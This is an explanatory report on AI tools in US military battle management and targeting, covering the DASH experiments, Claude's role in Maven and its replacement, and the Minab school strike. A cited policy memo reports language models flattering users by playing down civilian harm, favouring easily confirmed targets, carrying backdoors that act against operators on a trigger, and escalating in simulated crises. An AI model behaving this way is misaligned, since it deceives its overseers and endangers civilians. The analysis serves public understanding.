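The human planners also worked under unusual handicaps, Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered this material under pressure the organisers had deliberately created.

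The 48 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often battle managers produce workable plans in their normal jobs. It may be a better guide to a large war, in which exhausted crews would face problems they had never practised. Software would be valuable there for supplying details that crews might forget, such as a missile's range, provided the data were correct. The DASH-3 organisers supplied the data, but real planners have to find much of theirs in squadrons' private records.

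The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, which was Claude's example of what went wrong in DASH-2, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The 97 per cent score therefore does not show that the tools had learned to avoid using infrared weapons in cloud.

The tests also had no live enemy to shoot down a tanker, jam a data link or feed the software false information, so a course of action that looked sound in them might still fail once an opponent reacted to it. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

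The published results contain little information about omissions. A solicitation for the course-of-action task, posted on governmentcontracts.us, included the question of how many "decision opportunities" participants would recognise or miss. The Air Force released no such count for DASH-3, and no full dataset from any round appears to be public. DASH-3 had only seven development teams and an unpublished number of crews, so outsiders cannot tell how much the results varied between crews or problems.

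### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks from 2025 in an experiment called MASH. One company's tool produced a list of possible actions, which went to a second company's weapon-matching tool and then to a third's planning tool. The Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator", software that passed data between them. The orchestrator also gave operators the same screen whichever company's tools were running, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

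Linking tools in this way can also pass errors from one tool to the next. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time. A person who checks the result between steps can stop an early error from spreading, but checking uses up some of the time saved.

The only speed figure came from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but with the tool it could complete five or six. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice on similar problems. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that data analysis was still under way but that early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes".

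The next round took place in July. According to G2Xchange's summary, the solicitation was for software that could help position and supply forces by finding gaps, weighing trade-offs and assessing an enemy's possible counter-moves. A caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* instead describes tools for recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. The organisers may have widened the task after the solicitation.

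The July scenario addressed some weaknesses of the earlier ones by including logistics and changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. Ohlund said the experiments would move beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to problems with no perfect answer. Crews and developers could see performance measurements immediately after each run, but the official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), contains none of them. It reports that the data supported the view that software can free up an operator's attention, but doesn't quantify the effect. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered the announcement in September and added no performance figures.

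### Did better tools explain the improvement?

In July 2025, the AI tools' reported errors were on par with people's, and by September the best tool was reported to score twice as high as people. Better tools may explain the change, which would suggest that model quality matters. The algorithm correction in DASH-2 supports that explanation, because Ohlund expected it to add more than 20 percentage points without any change to the crew, the screen or the authority to decide. However, his figure was an estimate, because the company had not made the correction before the test.

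But the task changed too. Choosing a weapon is closer to a battle manager's normal work than building a plan that involves ships and satellites. If people found the second task much harder, their gap with the software could have grown even if the software had not improved. The Air Force gave no viability percentage for people in DASH-2, so it is impossible to tell how much their performance fell.

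The developers had also learned more about the work. Several companies continued from DASH-2 to DASH-3, and Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* describes an earlier week-long sprint on the same course-of-action task, held in September 2024 with eight industry teams. Any company that returned a year later would have had an advantage largely unrelated to the underlying model.

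Data preparation also contributed to the best result. Before the test, the company that scored 97 per cent had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. In DASH-2, some tools had failed to recognise a type of message, and companies had struggled to combine the data sources. Preparing data counts as integration design under the definitions used so far, even when the AI company's staff do it.

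The organisers could separate the two explanations by running the best tool on the original spreadsheets and giving its cleaned data to the other tools. If the other tools then scored nearly as well, most of the best tool's advantage would have come from preparing the data. The orchestrator built for MASH would make such tests easier, because it lets the organisers replace one company's tool while keeping the screen and the other tools the same.

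*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews in the first sprint worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Practice might have made them faster the second time even without the tools. Having half the crews use the AI first would have shown how much practice contributed. A sevenfold gain is probably too large for practice alone, but practice could easily explain smaller differences between tools or rounds.

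### From drafting options to judging them

Operators came to trust the tools more as they used them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, was sceptical at first but came to regard some of the output as "80% solutions", good enough to build on. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said during DASH-2 that he would automatically think of a surveillance aircraft when he needed sensors on something, but that a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

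Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software therefore helps him most when it suggests something he knows little about, but he is also least able to spot errors in those suggestions. An Air Force battle manager might notice if the software proposed an infrared weapon in cloudy conditions but miss a similar mistake about a satellite.

The battle managers' job is changing along with their trust in the software. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes people who help create the options from people who receive a computer's sorted and ranked recommendations and "just make some final decisions". The test series is moving towards the second role. At MASH, the Air Force called its operators "expert evaluators" and asked them to look for flaws in the software's reasoning.

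Judging a plan can be easier than writing one. Someone who overlooks a jammer's range while drafting under pressure may still check it when reviewing a finished plan that depends on it. But the controlled studies of automation bias found that reviewers can miss an AI's errors, especially when it makes few. The Air Force has not published how many unworkable options its crews caught or how many workable ones they rejected. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell from the 97 per cent figure for the software's drafts how many of the plans a crew would have sent to a commander were workable.

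Battle managers who stop drafting attack options may also lose the knowledge they need to judge them, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. The DASH crews had learned to plan without AI, so how well they reviewed its options may not predict how well people who train with the tools from the start will do.

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an Army brigade, by contrast, did not find AI helpful for generating courses of action but used it to send out a warning order in under half an hour. That left the staff more time to test their own plans in war games.

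Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of the Air Force's command software, favoured another safeguard. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues for keeping each use of AI narrow enough that operators have a good sense of what the answer should look like. The single-task sprints of 2025 suited that approach, but MASH made it harder to follow because operators had to judge the combined output of three tools across air, space, cyber, sea and land.

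## Language models in command software, 2024–2026

Cropsey's advice to keep each use of AI narrow is hard to follow with large language models, because a single model can answer questions, summarise reports, draft plans and write software. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. Claude then supplied the Maven Smart System's language-model functions until the Pentagon ordered the model removed in March 2026. The Pentagon was replacing Claude but keeping the rest of the platform, so the order created a rough test of how much the model matters.

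### What the models do in Maven

Maven's language models work mainly with text, including the lists of labels that its computer vision produces. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An analyst might ask which buildings the same type of lorry has visited every night for a week. Batir also said the models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

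CSIS describes several of the tools, based on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads answers questions about files that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides agents, which are assistants that can use other software and choose their next step based on the result. Maven Logic lets staff build their own functions on a language model without writing code. Another tool includes a searchable library of the rules on releasing intelligence to allies.

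Most of the evidence on language models in command software comes from the supplier or from people who worked on the programme. A 2023 Palantir video showed an analyst asking an AI assistant about a battlefield and receiving proposed courses of action, but the company was still planning these functions. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which Maven took in detections from another company's AI and an agent answered questions about them. Such demonstrations show what the software can do, but not how often soldiers use it or how often its answers are right.

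### Following one question

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its training on books, websites and computer code ends before it is installed, so it contains no information about what a drone filmed this morning. The surrounding software has to find the relevant records and give them to the model along with the user's question, a method called retrieval.

Suppose a missile launcher has left its warehouse and an analyst types, "Where have we seen launchers within 30 kilometres since Monday?" A retrieval-based system would handle the question roughly as follows.

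| Step | What happens | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst types it in ordinary language | "Launchers" could include possible sightings or only confirmed ones |
| Search | The software turns the question into a database search | The search misses a report that calls the vehicle a "TEL", a military abbreviation for a mobile launcher |
| Records | The databases return whatever the analyst has clearance to see | A detection is false, a report is out of date, or a classification rule hides one |
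| Answer | The model summarises the records and ranks the sites | It counts one vehicle twice, leaves out a source's doubts or invents a detail |
| Check | The analyst compares the answer with the records | The analyst reads only the summary |

A failed search can be a fault of either integration or the model, because a better model might have known to try the abbreviation.

Missing records are especially hard to notice. If ten relevant reports each describe a different launcher and the search finds seven, the model can summarise all seven perfectly and still leave out three launchers. An analyst who opens every source behind the answer will find nothing wrong. To find the gap, someone has to search again in another way, which takes up some of the time the tool saved.

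The analyst's follow-up questions can introduce new errors. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a target about to move. The analyst asks for new strike options that use only forces already in the area. The system proposes a weapon with a larger blast radius and updates the collateral damage estimate, so the commander and the lawyer can weigh the added risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

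In that example the software works as it should. If the model instead repeated the estimate for the first weapon, the number would look plausible and would have been correct earlier. Showing the figure directly from the program that calculates it, beside the weapon's name, would avoid relying on the model to copy it correctly.

### Inconsistency and escalation

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. One contractor told Reuters, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that xAI's Grok model often did so. The contractor, who thought Claude was the best model, gave no count of the inconsistent answers.

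Some variation between answers is normal, because these models usually pick each next word partly at random from the likely ones. The underlying records may also have changed between two queries. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but this makes the answers more consistent, not necessarily more accurate. A model that relies on an outdated record can give the same wrong location ten times in a row.

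Rosen and Anderson-Samways list other faults that researchers have observed in experiments with the most capable models. A model may tell its users what they want to hear, for instance by playing down civilian harm that would complicate a mission. If its training rewards confirmed targets, it may learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. Someone who tampers with a model can make it behave normally in tests and then act against its operators when a particular trigger appears.

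The memo also cites research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading models showed a strong bias towards escalation when time was short. It does not name the models or report how often they escalated, so readers cannot judge from it whether newer models do better. The memo suggests that a model may focus on winning the immediate fight and give too little weight to the political consequences.

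That finding matters more when a staff asks a model to interpret an enemy's intentions and draft a response than in a search for launchers, where it has little bearing. For example, an enemy might switch on its air defence radars either for an exercise or to prepare for war. A model biased towards escalation might rank a strike on the radars first, and a commander with minutes to decide may not ask for other options.

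A more capable model will not necessarily be less aggressive, because planning an attack well is a different skill from judging whether to attack. Staff would therefore need to repeat such tests with each new model. The memo relies on laboratory evidence and says only that these faults could plausibly occur in military operations.

### The fivefold claim

According to CSIS, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image analysis, told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would make targeting 50 times faster than before Maven. The fivefold gain is the best-known figure for what language models added to Maven.

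Another version of the claim is about the number of targets rather than time. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which summarizes an excerpt from Manson's book, says language models raised the number of targets American forces hit in a day from the 1,000 credited to computer vision to 5,000. That increase would not necessarily mean each target took less time, because a staff could work on five times as many at once.

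The XVIII Airborne Corps had already mentioned 5,000 targets a day to GAO, but only as something it hoped better AI would make possible. The later figure may likewise describe what the software could handle rather than what anyone has done with it. On the first day of the Iran war, when Maven was using Claude, US forces struck just over 1,000 targets, about the number attributed to computer vision alone. Manson told Hendrix that even this total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The total also does not disprove the fivefold claim, because the supply of aircraft and weapons may have limited the number of strikes.

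Under Amdahl's law, language models could make the whole process five times faster only if they sped up tasks that previously took at least 80 per cent of the time. If a target takes 60 minutes and staff spend 48 of them reading reports and writing documents, doing that work instantly would leave 12 minutes, a fivefold gain. If they spend only 30 minutes on it, language models could at most double the speed.

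A gain of that size is possible for a staff that mostly handles documents. But it is unclear from the claim which tasks the official measured, whether the staff did them in an exercise or a war, or how many mistakes they made before and after.

### The case for model quality

Model quality may matter more with language models, partly because a better one can improve every function that uses it. A vision model that recognises launchers more accurately may not improve a legal review or an ammunition report, while a language model that reads more accurately could help with both, and with the search for launchers.

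Small improvements in accuracy at each step also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to turn a question into a draft plan, and any mistake spoils the result. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the success rate rises to about 82 per cent. People could achieve the same rate with the less accurate agent by catching and correcting four in five of its mistakes, but they would have to check all 20 steps.

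Better models can also do some of the integration work. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven used prompts (written instructions for a model) and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A model that writes reliable software can help connect a squadron's private records to a planning tool, and some of the benefit of better integration then comes from the better model.

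Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the leading company can change every month, or perhaps every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If models improve that quickly, a staff using a year-old model could be at a serious disadvantage even with excellent screens and training.

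The DASH tests offer some support. The best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as people's, though it succeeded partly because its data had been carefully prepared.

However, much of the strategy is about integration. It requires systems whose components the Pentagon can replace individually without the main contractor's help, gives officials who refuse a data request seven days to justify the refusal, and creates a board to waive rules that slow adoption. It also argues that existing workflows need to be redesigned around AI. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that this is the third such strategy in four years and that the order to make data centrally available is four years old. That suggests the Pentagon has struggled to carry out the integration it has ordered.

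*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), an analysis from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, argues that the plan could help the United States learn and replace failed tools faster than China. But it warns that forced data sharing gives spies and hackers more to attack. Hegseth accepts such trade-offs in his memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not do what its operators intend.

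The strategy measures progress by how fast tools reach users, how quickly operations run, how much people use AI and its effect on missions. It also orders tests of whether models answer objectively, but it does not require anyone to count the AI errors that people catch. Staff could improve the speed and usage figures by checking AI output less. One official told Vincent about refusing to see staff whose work had not gone through AI at least once, which teaches people to use the tools but not necessarily when to reject their output.

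The 30-day rule may also conflict with requirements from Congress. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, compares the rule with binding provisions in the 2026 defence act. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the act provides for a team to develop a standard way to assess AI models. If a proper assessment takes three months, the Pentagon can't both complete it before deployment and deploy each new model within 30 days.

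### Replacing Claude

The dispute that led to Claude's removal was about permitted uses, not performance. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally named the company a supply-chain risk, which O'Brien and Toropin (2026) call unprecedented in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Defence users and contractors had six months to stop using its products.

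Palantir has said its software is "model-agnostic", meaning it works with different language models, and commercial customers can choose from a catalogue. But Claude was the first leading model on the classified networks, and Michael said the Pentagon had depended on one supplier, Anthropic. CSIS quotes him as saying it was not possible to "just turn on a few other models" there, because connecting a model to these protected systems takes a lot of work.

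Palantir's software may accept any model, but somebody still has to install a new one on secure computers and get it approved. Scientific American reports that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Developers also have to retest each prompt and workflow, because two models can respond differently to the same instruction. One Reuters source expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven.

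Air Force Times reports that, in the meantime, some staff went back to Excel for searches of large datasets that Claude had done for them. It also reports that developers faced losing agents they had built to sift through data, and that some delayed the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. Operators also had to learn a new model's typical mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 suffered from not knowing when their system was likely to be wrong, and frequent model changes could leave operators in a similar position.

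Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude varied widely. Joe Saunders, the head of a software security contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected to need more than a month just to begin. Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would use Maven without Claude, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

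On 10 September Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", about 90 per cent of the overall transition was complete, and the rest would follow by the end of the month. If "months" means at least two, Maven changed models within about four months of the order. That is much less time than Saunders estimated, but several times the 30 days the strategy allows for an update. Replacing a supplier is harder than installing the same supplier's newer version, so ordinary updates may still meet the strategy's target.

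The switch shows that Maven did not depend permanently on one company's model, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the new models work better or worse. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Earlier in the year, the staff and contractors who spoke to Reuters had considered Claude superior. Michael was defending his department's decision, while some of the staff and contractors had invested time in Claude. The users may also have been comparing a new version of ChatGPT with an older version of Claude.

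A fair comparison would give each model the same questions, records and interface, and measure omitted reports, invented details and time taken. The Pentagon had a good opportunity to run one when it changed models, but no such results are public. The return to Excel shows that having a language model saved some people work, but it doesn't show how much the choice between leading models matters.

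On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court upheld a separate designation the Pentagon had made under a second law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

At the end of August, the Pentagon gave its staff more models for unclassified work by adding Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a portal that already offered Google's Gemini, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Less than two weeks later, one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal, which could not connect to other software, build agents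 or work inside an email inbox. The models also differed, so the twelvefold gap does not measure the effect of integration alone.

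## The Iran air campaign and the Minab school strike, 2026

The Maven Smart System was still using Claude when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Prospect cites a Washington Post report that, in the first 24 hours, US forces used the most advanced AI they had ever taken to war. That morning at least one US missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

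### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Democracy Now!, the Trump administration's count had reached 11,000 by 31 March. A week later, the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000 (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

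The first day was probably the busiest because so much of the work was already done. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and a force that attacks first can have its missiles and aircraft ready. The first-day total therefore reflects years of preparation as well as the speed of the software. Many old target records also went into use at once.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as US forces struck. It is unclear how much the two sets overlap, and nobody has published how many suggestions commanders rejected.

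Even if the records were correct for 99.9 per cent of 13,000 targets, they would be wrong for 13.

### What commanders say AI did

Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the next day that Maven also matched units to targets and generated courses of action. Klare adds that commanders could list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

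These statements describe how quickly staff worked. Officials also argue that this speed let US forces disable Iranian units and keep them from recovering. This is plausible, because a radar destroyed in the first hour cannot guide missiles against the second wave of aircraft, and a quick strike can hit a launcher that would have moved by the next day.

The public evidence for that effect is mostly a count of targets struck. The White House total includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. These counts cannot show whether Iran's commanders lost contact with their units or its air defences stopped working. Better evidence would compare how fast Iranian missile launches fell with an estimate of how fast they would have fallen with the same aircraft and bombs but slower planning, but no such comparison is public.

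US forces were still striking Iran in July, so hitting 13,000 targets had not ended the war. The number of targets hit is therefore a poor measure of success. Speed may still have helped, because a slower campaign might have gone worse.

### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes it as one of more than 30 schools with that name. The schools served families close to the Guard and other state institutions, but some pupils in Minab were simply local children.

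The school building had once been part of the base, and satellite images from 2013 show it inside the compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

On the morning of the attack, bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40. Staff at the school phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Accounts differ on when the missiles hit Minab. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), while witnesses in testimony collected by Airwars (2026) put it between 11:16 and 11:20. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the school's first notice and the strike. An injured teacher recalled a second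 missile less than a minute after the first.

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. It puts the maximum death toll at 168, the same total Iranian state media reported in the first days. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Some articles give higher totals, in one case 168 children and 14 adults, perhaps because the writers mistook the early total for the number of children.

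The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cites an official who said a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. Video shows what look like Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the war uses. President Trump suggested that Iran or another country had fired them, and the administration has not formally accepted responsibility.

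In September a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd. Central Command denies attacking Lamerd. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". If so, the missiles hit their intended target, but the planners had misidentified the building.

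### A record that nobody corrected

The military keeps its authoritative target records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. Some target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, before Maven.

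In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the finding never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school and that the people who developed targets did not know.

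The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, around three years after the fence went up. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a playground and sports markings had also appeared years before the attack. Someone who checked the old imagery for signs of civilian use could therefore have noticed the mistake. The imagery's age matters more for a clinic that the strikes also hit, because the clinic was not walled off from the base until about 2024.

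If planners used that imagery to estimate civilian harm, it was also far older than the 90-day limit in the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction.

The platform staff use to develop targets displayed alerts that intelligence on sites in Iran was out of date and needed checking. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes, three sources told CNN. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. In their view, this contributed directly to the strike on the school, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*.

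A general alert does not tell a commander which records are wrong, so it is easy to dismiss if it appears on a large share of the list. The sources did not say how many targets had one. If most did, commanders had to choose between a long delay and ignoring the alerts.

### The checks before the strike

Several checks could still have caught the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for targets that planners choose in advance. Military lawyers examine the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, the reviewers can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said whether anyone asked for this comparison in Minab. Reviewers who trusted the target's record would have had little reason to request it.

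Target vetting by outside analysts is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether that review included outside vetting. If it did, the vetting failed, perhaps because the outside analysts used the same database.

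The military also had fewer people whose job was to protect civilians. A US official told Bowman and colleagues that Central Command had only one staff member assigned to reducing civilian casualties. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from 40 people to nine during 2025. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told AP that the cuts had stopped its work on updating no-strike lists.

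The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated the wider programme for reducing civilian harm and found that in February 2025 officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. The defense secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but commands and services lost or reassigned many of the staff anyway. The Army stopped paying red team instructors, who train people to challenge a plan's assumptions and prevent mistaken identifications.

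However, the wrong entry in the database was years older than the cuts. Bryant also said that when he worked at the centre, which he joined in 2024, staff knew the no-strike list was out of date. The inspector general found that the programme was struggling to hire qualified people before anyone proposed cutting it. A fully staffed team would have had a better chance of catching the error, but the existing team had not corrected the entry before the cuts.

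According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in the recommendations and that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike.

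The UN mission gives an additional reason for the attack. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), it found that US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. The two accounts are compatible, since a report about a commander could have moved a site already on the list into the first day's strikes. In that case, the report would have needed a separate check even if the database had been corrected, but the correction would still have shown planners that the commander was supposedly in a school.

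### Human error or too much trust in AI?

Early accounts blamed people. On 11 March The New York Times quoted officials who called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and build target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the target.

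By September, Bloomberg's sources were describing compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence, as parts of the chain of failures. Klare had already reported in May, citing a preliminary Central Command assessment, that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. Klare still considered AI's role unclear.

The accounts partly concern different steps. People created the database record and failed to update it, software reportedly carried the error into a list of recommended targets, and people approved the strike. Someone tracing the false information to its source will blame the analysts, while others asking why nobody caught it may blame trust in the software.

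People disagree about whether staff would have checked more carefully without Maven. Bloomberg's sources said the system cut the time needed to compile proposed target lists from hours to minutes. An analyst compiling a list by hand might notice a playground, but might also copy the entry from the database. People had reviewed this building several times without correcting the record, so working by hand would not necessarily have caught the error. To show that overreliance on AI made a difference, investigators would need to know how staff handled similar records before they had the software.

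The role of the language model is even less certain. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, citing The New York Times, notes that staff did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-powered tools for this attack. Maven could have recommended the site by filtering a database for Revolutionary Guard facilities, which requires no language model.

The legal commentary *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed, so the military can make mistakes of this kind without it. A second legal commentary, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris,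 2026), argues that AI can amplify existing failures and make them routine even when it does not create the faulty intelligence. Both arguments can be right, because a military that works faster acts on more of the errors already in its database.

Officials have repeatedly answered concerns about AI by saying that people make the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made that decision in Minab, and no public account contradicts him. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

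Human approval does not settle how much the software influenced the decision, because a person can decide deliberately on false information, as the captain of the Vincennes did. Approval does matter for responsibility, however. The UN mission judged that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence. If commanders did dismiss alerts about outdated intelligence, they would have knowingly accepted that risk, which would support the finding.

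### Would a different repair have stopped the strike?

The table gives a separate judgement for each link on whether a better model, a better data connection or a slower approval would probably have saved the school. These judgements are based on the reported facts, and the unpublished investigation could change them.

| Link | Better model | Better data connection | Slower approval |
|---|---|---|---|
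| Outdated military label | Possibly, by noticing the new fence | Probably, if other databases could update or challenge the entry | Only if staff looked beyond the label |
| The analyst's 2019 finding | No, because a person had already found the change | Probably | Possibly, if staff searched other tools |
| Seven-year-old imagery | Possibly, by comparing it with a new image | Possibly, if new images appeared beside the record | Probably, if staff examined a new image |
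| Bypassed warnings | No, because the warnings were correct | No, because they were already in the software | Probably, if approval required a fresh check |
| Uncertain vetting | Unlikely | Probably, if the outside analysts saw the 2019 finding | Possibly |
| Fewer civilian-harm staff | Possibly, by doing some of their checks | Unlikely without people to use it | Possibly, if specialists examined the site |
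| Maven's recommendation | Not if it used the same record | Probably, if it could also search public sources | Possibly, if staff checked independent evidence |

The missing link to the 2019 finding is the clearest case. An analyst had identified the site as a school nearly seven years before the strike, and that information only had to reach the people choosing targets. Military experts told Albergotti that a target staff recognised as a school would have come off the list. Commanders who ignored the alerts about old data might have ignored this as well, but an analyst's report that the site is a school is much harder to dismiss than a notice that a record needs checking.

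Slower approval would have helped only if staff had used the time to look at new evidence. The amount of work was manageable. If checking a recent image and a public map took a hypothetical 30 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or five hours for 100 analysts. Finding 100 qualified people could be difficult, though. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field and that he could barely find people for it even in 2017.

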